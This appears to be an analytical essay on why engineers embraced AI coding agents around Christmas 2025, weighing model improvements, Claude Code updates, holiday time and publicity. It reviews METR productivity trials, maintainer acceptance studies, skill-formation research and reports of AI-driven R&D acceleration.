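Several accounts came from people with nothing to sell. Heinemeier Hansson and the builder of Nexus were using agents for their own companies' work. Woolf started as a skeptic, and the embedded engineer would have been happy to say that agents were useless for low-level code. These accounts make it hard to believe that vendors invented the change, but they don't show how big it was, because these people could still misjudge how much time the tools saved them.

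Doubters can also have a financial interest in their position. The Codemanship blogger has taught test-driven development for about 25 years, and that training is worth more if teams need to keep practising it. That interest doesn't make the argument about comprehension debt wrong, just as Holland's job doesn't change the fact that his image converter works.

### Engineers who believed it and were sad

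Other engineers accepted that the agents worked but were unhappy about what that meant for them. In *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, Orosz wrote that AI already produced code faster than he did, with similar results, and outperformed him in languages he knew less well. To him, it felt as though "something valuable is being taken away, and suddenly".

Coding had been hard for him to learn. He remembered a daunting first university class in C and feeling lost in the complex code at his first job. Some of his best memories were of holding several ideas in his head as he typed them out, then running the program and seeing it work. He admitted he hadn't loved all of it, because that kind of concentration is tiring and makes it hard to estimate how long a job will take. But he didn't know whether he would still get the same satisfaction from coding.

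Adam Tornhill had programmed for almost four decades. In *November Inflection*, Fowler quotes him as saying that he wrote his last lines of code by hand sometime in late 2025, without realising they were the last. He has since shipped plenty of code, all written by agents under his direction.

Andrew Duca, the founder of a cryptocurrency tax company, was sadder about his skill losing its value than about losing the pleasure of using it. He told Olson that his skill was "literally one-shotted by Claude Code", meaning that the agent does the work correctly on its first attempt. Olson found that others had also felt awe and then sadness when they saw how easily the program could match what they had learned over a career.

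Duca also runs the company, so when programming skill gets cheaper, he loses as a programmer but saves money as an employer. The engineers he decided not to hire only lose. His estimate of a fivefold gain would cut a 40-hour week of work to eight hours, saving 32. The developers in DX's data reported saving about four hours a week on average. A founder who knows all of his own code may well gain more than the average employee, but other companies would be unwise to plan their hiring around his estimate.

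By February, about 20 engineering leaders had told Orosz that their teams were shrinking. One, at a 200-year-old agricultural company, said teams of six to ten people were becoming teams of three or four. Rajan disagreed, saying that Atlassian's teams were building more and not necessarily getting smaller. Orosz expected expertise in one set of tools and the ability to work in many languages to lose value, and engineers with broader judgment to become more valuable. Even if he is right, there could be fewer jobs if each company needs only three or four such engineers.

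Ben Werdmuller, a programmer who writes about technology, expected the industry to split between "outcome-driven" people, who can't wait to put their work in front of users, and "process-driven" people, who get their meaning from the engineering itself and are upset at losing it. Manton Reece (2026) quoted the remark on 1 January, and Willison (2026) copied it to his blog the next day. Reece had been saying much the same, and asked whether the art was in the engineering or in the final product.

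In March, Les Orchard wrote that nobody had noticed the split between "craft-lovers" and "make-it-go people" earlier because they worked side by side, writing code by hand in the same editors and languages. Their different reasons for doing it became visible, he wrote, once they could choose whether to write the code themselves (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The division is useful but a bit too neat, because Orosz is on both sides. He happily spent the holidays shipping features he had wanted for months, then wrote about his grief. The division also makes it too easy to dismiss a practical warning as nostalgia. An engineer who wants to keep writing code by hand may simply enjoy it, or may be thinking about who will understand the system when it fails.

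## Why the reaction came a month after the release

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, but most of the engineers who celebrated it or grieved over it did so from late December onwards. The gap is a little shorter than it looks, because subscribers to Pro, the cheaper of the two individual plans, had to buy extra usage to run the model in Claude Code until 3 December, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). Some heavy users also changed how they worked before they posted about it. Cherny's month of 259 pull requests began in late November, and Karpathy handed most of his coding to agents during December. That still leaves several weeks in which the model drew little reaction.

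The delay has four main explanations, which lead to different predictions. The model may have become capable enough to be useful for most work, or Anthropic may have improved the harness in December. Programmers may have needed free time and larger usage limits before they could try it properly. Or the famous posts may have led people to try the tool and then write posts of their own.

| Explanation | When users should notice a change | Should users of rival agents notice one too? |
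|---|---|---|
| The model crossed a threshold | From 24 November, once they try harder tasks | Only if the rival models also improved |
| The harness improved | Just after a particular December update | No |
| People had time and larger limits | When the holidays begin, with a drop in January | Yes |
| Attention fed on itself | After 26 December | Yes, if the posts praise agents in general |

### How a small gain can feel like a jump

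On 4 January, Willison argued on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were only incrementally better than earlier models, but had tipped "across an invisible capability line", opening up many harder coding problems. In May, he wrote in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that coding agents had gone from "often-work to mostly-work". He attributed the change to training: for most of a year, OpenAI and Anthropic had rewarded models for code that passed automatic checks.

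A small gain can have this effect when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and one failure ruins the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 100 steps, a model that gets 98% of steps right completes 13% of tasks, and one that gets 99.5% right completes 61%.

| Steps in the task | Completed at 98% per step | Completed at 99.5% per step |
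|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 100 | 13% | 61% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 22% |

Someone who checks every step would hardly notice a difference of 1.5 percentage points, but for someone who hands over whole tasks, it would turn a tool that usually failed into one that usually works.

Real agents don't fit these assumptions very well, mainly because they notice and repair some of their errors. If the 98% model repairs three-quarters of its mistakes before they do damage, its effective success rate is 99.5% and it also completes 61% of the long tasks. A harness that made the agent check its work more often could produce the same jump without any change to the model.

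Repairs can also go wrong. A commenter on *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, a LessWrong post from the day after Karpathy's, was using Claude Code to let a program resume a session after losing its connection. The program had to wait for the server to finish its current task before catching up, or it would miss the result, but Claude Code kept planning to catch up immediately. The commenter supplied a design that worked, and the agent wrote it into the plan correctly but left the crucial change out of the code. When tests caught the fault, the agent tried to fix it with a method that wasn't in the plan. It corrected this only after the commenter told it to reread the plan.

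### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons give a rough check on whether Opus 4.5 was a jump in capability. METR (2026) estimated its horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, which means it should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and one of the method's main authors had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work by itself, and models usually finish these tasks much faster. Users also can't safely hand over every task shorter than five hours, since some work is only worth automating if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

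According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. If errors struck at a constant rate, as in the step arithmetic, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or roughly an hour and a half. On these figures, Opus 4.5 was better than its predecessors at long tasks but no more dependable on short ones, which doesn't fit Willison's "mostly-work" account. But the 80% figure is shaky. METR fits one simple curve to all the results, so better performance on the longest tasks can pull the 80% horizon down.

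If the pattern is real, it would help explain the delay. A programmer who spent early December fixing small bugs would have seen little improvement. The difference would show up on a project that takes a person most of a day, and many people had no time for one until the holidays.

A LessWrong commenter also looked for a sudden change in METR's data, using a standard statistical test that Google's Gemini coded. The commenter found that the doubling time shortened from about eight months to five at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with no significant break after that. This is weak evidence against a jump at Opus 4.5, because one new model at the end of a series can hardly establish a new trend.

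METR's estimates rose quickly after that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the estimate at about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell the newest models apart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models were still improving fast at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills were getting harder to measure. If models have to reach some threshold before people can use them for their own work, steady progress would be enough to carry them past it, even without a break in METR's curve.

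### What changed in Claude Code in December

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, found the timing odd. He had used coding agents extensively for six to nine months, and the improvement seemed to him to come at least weeks after Anthropic put Opus 4.5 into Claude Code. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if a small product change had produced massive gains, "real (or perceived)". Ivers, in *December Awakening*, also partly credited harness improvements in December but didn't name any.

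Anthropic lists 17 versions of Claude Code between 2 and 19 December. Many of the changes are trivial, such as a fix for a timer that displayed "11m 60s". A few could have made a noticeable difference:

- On 6 December, agents became able to run in the background while the user did something else.
- On 10 December, the automatic summary of a full context window became instant, and agents working separately could send messages to wake the main one.
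- On 12 December, thinking mode came on by default for Opus 4.5.
- On 17 December, Claude Code gained a test version of a feature for controlling the Chrome browser.
- On 19 December, it gained a tool for finding where a piece of code is defined and everywhere it is used.

Thinking mode is the best candidate for Lambert's small change. Cherny used it for all his coding. Anyone who had left it off would have run the same model without step-by-step reasoning for 18 days, then got it automatically on 12 December. The browser feature could also have helped people who build websites, because it let the agent look at its own work.

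These dates fit an improvement shortly before the holidays, but a release note doesn't show how much a change helped. Anthropic lists no further versions until 7 January, so the Claude Code program stayed the same throughout the first wave of posts. (Anthropic could have changed something on its servers, which these notes wouldn't necessarily mention.)

### GPT-5.2 as a test

If something inside Claude Code caused the reaction, people using OpenAI's Codex shouldn't have noticed anything. Willison's January statement seemed to offer a neat comparison, because it dated both GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 to November, as Fowler did in May. Two rival models would then have reached the same capability threshold in the same month, and the reaction to both would have come only at Christmas.

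But both writers had the date wrong. OpenAI announced GPT‑5.2 on 11 December (*Introducing GPT‑5.2*, 2025) and GPT‑5.2‑Codex, the version for coding agents, on 18 December (*Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex*, 2025). A Codex user amazed by the new model over Christmas was reacting only a week after its release, so there is no month-long delay to explain. By September, Willison's *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026) instead paired Opus 4.5 with GPT‑5.1, which did come out in November. With that pairing the release dates coincide again, but the change also shows how easily people misremember which model impressed them and when.

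On 2 February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that Codex usage had doubled since GPT-5.2-Codex came out, and that more than a million developers had used the model in the past month. An update to Claude Code can't explain that growth. The growth doesn't help much in choosing among the other explanations, because within about two weeks Codex users got a new model, time off and doubled limits, and saw many posts about agents.

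The GitHub record of Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, suggests that time off wasn't the only cause. Willison (2026), in *november-2025-inflection*, wrote that Lütke contributed rarely through November and much more often in December, January and February. Time off may have got him started, but it's unlikely to explain why he was still coding in February. He used a different agent, Pi, for his work on Liquid in March.

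### Time to find out

Fowler treats the Christmas break as reinforcing the change, because it gave people who had been too busy with their day jobs a couple of weeks to try the new models. Time off can't be the whole cause, because programmers had holidays in earlier years without this result. The larger limits came too late to explain the first converts, because Anthropic doubled them only on 25 December, the day before Karpathy's post.

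*Are We In A Coding Overhang?* argued that agents could already do far more than people were asking of them. It called this unused capability an "overhang", a term from a 2020 post in which Andy Jones asked whether companies could already make language models much larger than GPT-3. In the coding case, the models already existed, but users weren't yet making full use of them.

The post quoted Cherny's example of a memory leak in Claude Code, a fault that makes a program hold on to memory it no longer needs. He began looking for it with the usual diagnostic tools. A colleague asked Claude, which found the fault and opened a pull request with a fix. Cherny said that new colleagues could use the model most effectively because they had no memories of what older models couldn't do. If even the creator of Claude Code underestimated Opus 4.5, other programmers could easily have taken a month to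 find out what it could do. They had learned from earlier models which jobs weren't worth trying, and had little reason to try them again in a busy week.

The overhang argument is less convincing if it means that the capability went unused all year. Karpathy was using agents daily in October and they still got in his way on nanochat, so he can't have missed their abilities simply because he hadn't tried them.

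Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence that users caught up gradually. It measured how long Claude Code worked before stopping. The longest turn in every thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic argued that better models alone would have produced sharp jumps, and that experienced users were probably also learning to trust the agent with more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750.

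After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggested that people might have returned from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work, which would fit the free-time explanation. But the number of users also doubled by mid-February, and that alone could have caused the drop.

This measure is a poor test for a threshold because it covers only the most extreme 0.1% of turns, and a better model may finish the same job sooner, which would hide an improvement. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, and human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Those figures suggest that the tool improved, but they don't show whether it did so in November.

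### Two later turning points

In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, written on the first anniversary of Opus 4.5, Willison (2026) called it the first model he had used in Claude Code "where the default result was generally the right thing". He also called the timing convenient, because people could spend the December holidays tinkering and were ready to use agents for real work by January. He sounds much surer than he did on release day, when he couldn't point to a clear difference from Sonnet 4.5, and some of that confidence may be hindsight.

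Willison's other two turning points didn't coincide with a holiday, so they are useful comparisons. The second was Claude Fable 5 in June, which could solve many problems by brute force given a clear goal and the right tools. Within days, he was writing about how "relentlessly proactive" it was. A big enough improvement can apparently be obvious at once, at least to someone who has learned what to try.

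The third was in 3D modelling and games, and again there was a delay. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In a talk three days later, Willison was still reassuring programmers that only humans could make a game fun. By 20 October he had told Opus 5.5 to make one of his own games a lot more fun, and after the model spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing it, the game was "deeply entertaining". So Willison, who tries new models constantly, took up to four weeks to discover this ability. He didn't need a holiday to find it, but he did have to think of asking. This makes the month between the release of Opus 4.5 and the wave of posts seem less strange.

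### Attention

Publicity increased the reaction. The LessWrong discussion began 12 hours after Karpathy's post and quoted it at length, and many more people then read about Claude Code in newsletters and newspapers that collected such posts. People were also more enthusiastic than the results justified. Willison admitted to a short bout of "LLM psychosis" over the holidays, when he started wildly ambitious projects to see how far the agents could go. One was a version of JavaScript written in Python, which he called buggy, slow and insecure. He has quietly retired quite a few of the others.

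But the famous posts can't explain why the people who wrote them were impressed in the first place. Karpathy had already switched to an agent in December, before he wrote his. The attention the posts drew is a much better explanation for why so many other people tried one in January.

### What would separate the explanations

The evidence best supports a combination of a better model and time to try it. Opus 4.5 could probably handle longer jobs than earlier models from the day it came out, but many programmers didn't try it on them until the holidays. Publicity then brought in far more people. The December updates may well have helped, especially thinking mode, but they can't explain why Codex grew. Whether Opus 4.5 crossed a capability threshold is the least certain part, since METR's estimates are too imprecise to confirm it and much of the testimony dates from after the surge of interest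 had begun.

Anthropic could settle much of this with the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions it has analysed, which came from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. If it compared similar tasks week by week, it could see whether success rose on 24 November, after the 12 December update, or only at Christmas. It could look at users who were already active before Karpathy's post to see how much changed without the publicity. Data from countries where 25 December is an ordinary working day would help isolate the effect of time off, because people there got the same model and the same doubled limits.

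Outsiders could test the harness by running Opus 4.5 on the same tasks in the 24 November and 19 December versions of Claude Code, with thinking on and off. They would have to do this before Anthropic retires the model in January.

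## Whether the gains hold when measured

The holiday posts treated four claims as one: that an agent writes code faster than a person, that work is therefore finished sooner, that the code is good enough to keep, and that the programmer loses nothing by not writing it. Any of these can be true while the next is false. For example, an agent may write a refund feature in ten minutes, but a colleague may then need two days to find out why it refunds some customers twice.

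Dogan's hour is evidence for the first claim only. Ubl's week concerns the second claim, and Holland's suggestion that people might not need to review the code depends on the third. Hardly anyone made the fourth claim outright, but Karpathy came close when he wrote that losing the ability to write code by hand mattered less than it might seem. None of them could compare their results with the same work done without an agent. METR has been trying to make that comparison since early 2025.

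### The slowdown of early 2025

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025, with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI on the tasks it suited, and the trial would have compared different kinds of task. When AI was allowed, most of them used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

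The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. According to Fortune, the result surprised the researchers, Joel Becker and Nate Rush, as well as the developers.

Those models are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about Opus 4.5. The gap between felt and real speed is more relevant, because it concerns how people judge their own work. Ubl's estimate of a year and Duca's of a fivefold gain are the same kind of estimate that these developers got wrong. Still, an error of that size wouldn't erase a large gain. The developers' tasks took about 1.5 times as long as they thought, and if Duca were wrong by the same factor, he would still be more than three times as fast.

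### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial with the same design in August 2025, using 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers had a median of 10 years' experience. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, cover more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories.

| Group | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
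| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time makes someone about 1.2 times as fast. Even a 38% cut, the most favourable end of that interval, makes them only 1.6 times as fast. Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither alone rules out that AI made no difference. The trial also started three months before Anthropic released Opus 4.5, so some of the work predates the model.

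METR doesn't trust these numbers and thinks the real gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to join the study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

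If developers hold back even a few of the tasks that an agent speeds up most, a trial can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with an agent, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with an agent. The agent cuts the total from 80 hours to 40. If the developer submits only the eight smaller tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

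Several other things went wrong:

- The pay fell from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with tasks they disliked.
- Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the longest ones, working by hand would look faster than it really was.
- Developers often did something else while an agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Cherny, with ten or more sessions open, would be almost impossible to time this way.
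- Some said that their finished work differed in quality, or in how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depending on whether they could use AI.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models do cause "material acceleration". That is probably right, but the argument relies partly on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and they were badly wrong about that in the first trial. They may also refuse to work without AI because they enjoy it more, whether or not it is faster. One of the original developers hesitated to return because "I really like using AI!" The Next Web goes further, arguing that developers' "dependency has outpaced the evidence" and that the net effect could be negative if agents create more bugs than they prevent. But misjudgment or enjoyment would have to be extreme to make a two-hour job seem like a twenty-hour one.

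### The same task for everyone

Giving everyone the same task stops them from choosing which work to submit. METR tried this in a pilot with a script for fine-tuning, or further training an existing model. Participants had eight hours of their own active working time to make the script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026).

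Everyone in the pilot had an agent, so the pilot can't show how much faster either group was than people coding by hand. Its task also suited agents well because it had an obvious score, the script's running time. Benchmark scores had improved between two models released after the holidays, and the pilot shows that people also got much faster with the newer one. A programmer who found Opus 4.5 only slightly helpful in January could have good reason to change their mind by the summer.

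### From faster code to finished work

Dogan's case showed that faster coding shortens a project only to the extent that coding was delaying it. The exception is when faster coding can replace some of the other work, as when a team builds every option instead of arguing about which to choose.

METR (2026) used a formula that allows for this. If coding took a share β of someone's time before AI, and is now g times faster, that person's output becomes

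U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

times what it was. The new term is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. At σ = 0 it can't make up for it at all, and the formula gives the same answer as in Dogan's case. METR didn't know the right value for AI research, so it tried a range.

For a hypothetical developer who spent half the week coding and now codes five times faster, the formula gives:

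| σ | Total output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times |
| 1 (the limit as σ approaches 1) | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 3.0 times |

A fivefold speedup in coding can therefore mean anything from a 70% overall gain to a tripling. Even if this developer's code took no time, the overall gain would be at most 2 times for σ = 0 and 4 times for σ = 0.5. Duca's fivefold gain is easier to believe if he spent nearly all his time coding, or if he could replace much of his other work with quickly written code.

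The AI companies have the most agents and have published some of the most detailed figures, but their findings differ. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and that DeepMind's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

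This is good evidence that writing most of the code with AI doesn't automatically make everything else faster, but weaker evidence that the agents contributed nothing. Progress may get harder as models improve, in which case agents could have helped a good deal by keeping the rise steady. AI research also needs huge amounts of computing. Unlike a company that builds websites, an AI lab may have to wait two months for a training run, however quickly someone wrote the code for it.

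A month later, by contrast, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Agents could have helped with individual models without changing the long-run trend, but the October report, unlike his remark, was supported by an index.

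METR examined Anthropic and reached a much higher estimate. It concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the change, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate's range was wide, from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Even if the estimate is correct, it offers very little support for the holiday claims, because it covers a year in which Anthropic replaced Opus 4.5 several times.

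OpenAI measured single tasks instead. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Ten months after Karpathy's post, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of these tasks when working alone, though a failed attempt can still save time for a person who steps in.

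These results look poor beside those from METR's tests. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that models usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark scores would predict. The predicted length was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He concluded that real work is far messier than the benchmarks.

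METR's own results suggest much the same reason for the gap. It also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody can check either job by running a test, the way Ubl could with just-bash.

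### Would a maintainer accept it?

Code can pass its tests and still not be good enough to keep. The maintainers who decide what goes into a project will have to look after each change for years. In March, METR (2026) reported what four maintainers thought of 296 changes written by AI for SWE-bench Verified. Between them, the four worked on scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, three of the benchmark's projects. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

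Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Because maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score and would count a model's 34% acceptance rate as 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests.

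Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. More seriously, others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem. This counts against Holland's hope of skipping review. OpenAI found the opposite fault in the same benchmark, whose tests also rejected some correct solutions.

The agents got only one attempt, which put them at a disadvantage because a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR also thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. But the agents benefited because maintainers were told to overlook missing tests. The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions, which gave the agents fewer chances to make mistakes.

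The newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, which came out before Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so Opus 4.5 may well have done better still. But these results don't show that Opus 4.5 fixed the problem.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the same question. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked of each change, "Would the maintainer actually merge this PR [pull request]?" A harder version followed on 27 October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).

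The instructions in FrontierCode 2.0 are deliberately incomplete. For example, a request might describe a bug in one part of the program without mentioning that a neighbouring part has the same bug. A good engineer would look for the second one and fix both. The agent is also supposed to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code, and write tests that would catch a mistake. Each task has blocking criteria, and a solution that fails any of them gets zero. Otherwise the score is a weighted total of everything the developers asked for.

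Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A solution can pass every blocking criterion and still lose points elsewhere, so 49.1% is not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. But a model a year newer than Opus 4.5 still got less than half the available credit, which makes it very hard to believe that people could safely stop reviewing code in January 2026.

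Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, and 45.5% on the new one, while Grok 4.7, a rival model, dropped from 47.6% to 28.6%. The new tasks need larger changes and have more blocking criteria, so models that scored fairly close together on easier work scored far apart on these tasks. Someone judging agents by small weekend jobs could miss the same difference.

Neither test applies very well to programs like Holland's, which only he maintains. If his image converter works and only he uses it, he can reasonably decide that its style doesn't matter. That stops being true once other people depend on the code, as they do with just-bash.

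### What programmers learn

Ubl had contrasted his own learning with an Anthropic experiment, which Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin described in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but had never worked with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each engineer had to build two features with Trio and then take a quiz on the ideas they had just used. They randomly chose which engineers could use an AI assistant to build the features.

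The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was largest on debugging questions, and debugging is the skill someone most needs to supervise an agent. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance.

Scores depended heavily on how people used the assistant. People who had the AI do the whole task, or kept asking it to fix their errors, averaged under 40%. Those who asked it to explain the code or the ideas behind it averaged 65% or more, about the same as people who worked without AI. One high-scoring group asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors, and they were also among the fastest.

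Ubl's experience fits that second pattern. However, only access to the assistant was randomly assigned, and participants chose how to use it. Those who asked good questions may have been more curious or capable to begin with, so the experiment doesn't prove that someone who delegated would learn as much by copying them. Some of the groups also had only a few people.

The engineers used a chat assistant beside their editor. A coding agent leaves its user less to do, so the loss could be greater with Claude Code, but the experiment didn't test an agent or follow anyone for months. It shows that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it. Karpathy worried about slowly losing an ability he already had, which a single quiz on a new library can't measure.

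### Projects nobody would have started

Karpathy considered the main benefit of agents to be projects that people wouldn't have started without them, and most of these studies leave those projects out. A trial that times the same kind of task with and without AI needs work that people would be willing to do either way. Some developers in METR's follow-up said they chose different kinds of task when they had agents, and METR warned that time saved on those tasks might not reflect the value gained.

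In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, in VibecodedThis, reports this figure but wrongly says that METR's follow-up trial never took place. The estimates are far more modest than the famous holiday claims, but they have the same problem as other self-reports, since people were judging the value of their own work.

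Counting activity isn't a reliable way to measure the gains either. VibecodedThis reports that Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of employees' token use because employees had gamed it.

METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Over several months, such a trial could compare what the two groups chose to build, whether anyone used it, and how much work it took to maintain. But it would need far more developers to detect the same effect, and many of them would have to agree to go without AI the whole time. METR already had trouble finding people who would do so for half their tasks.
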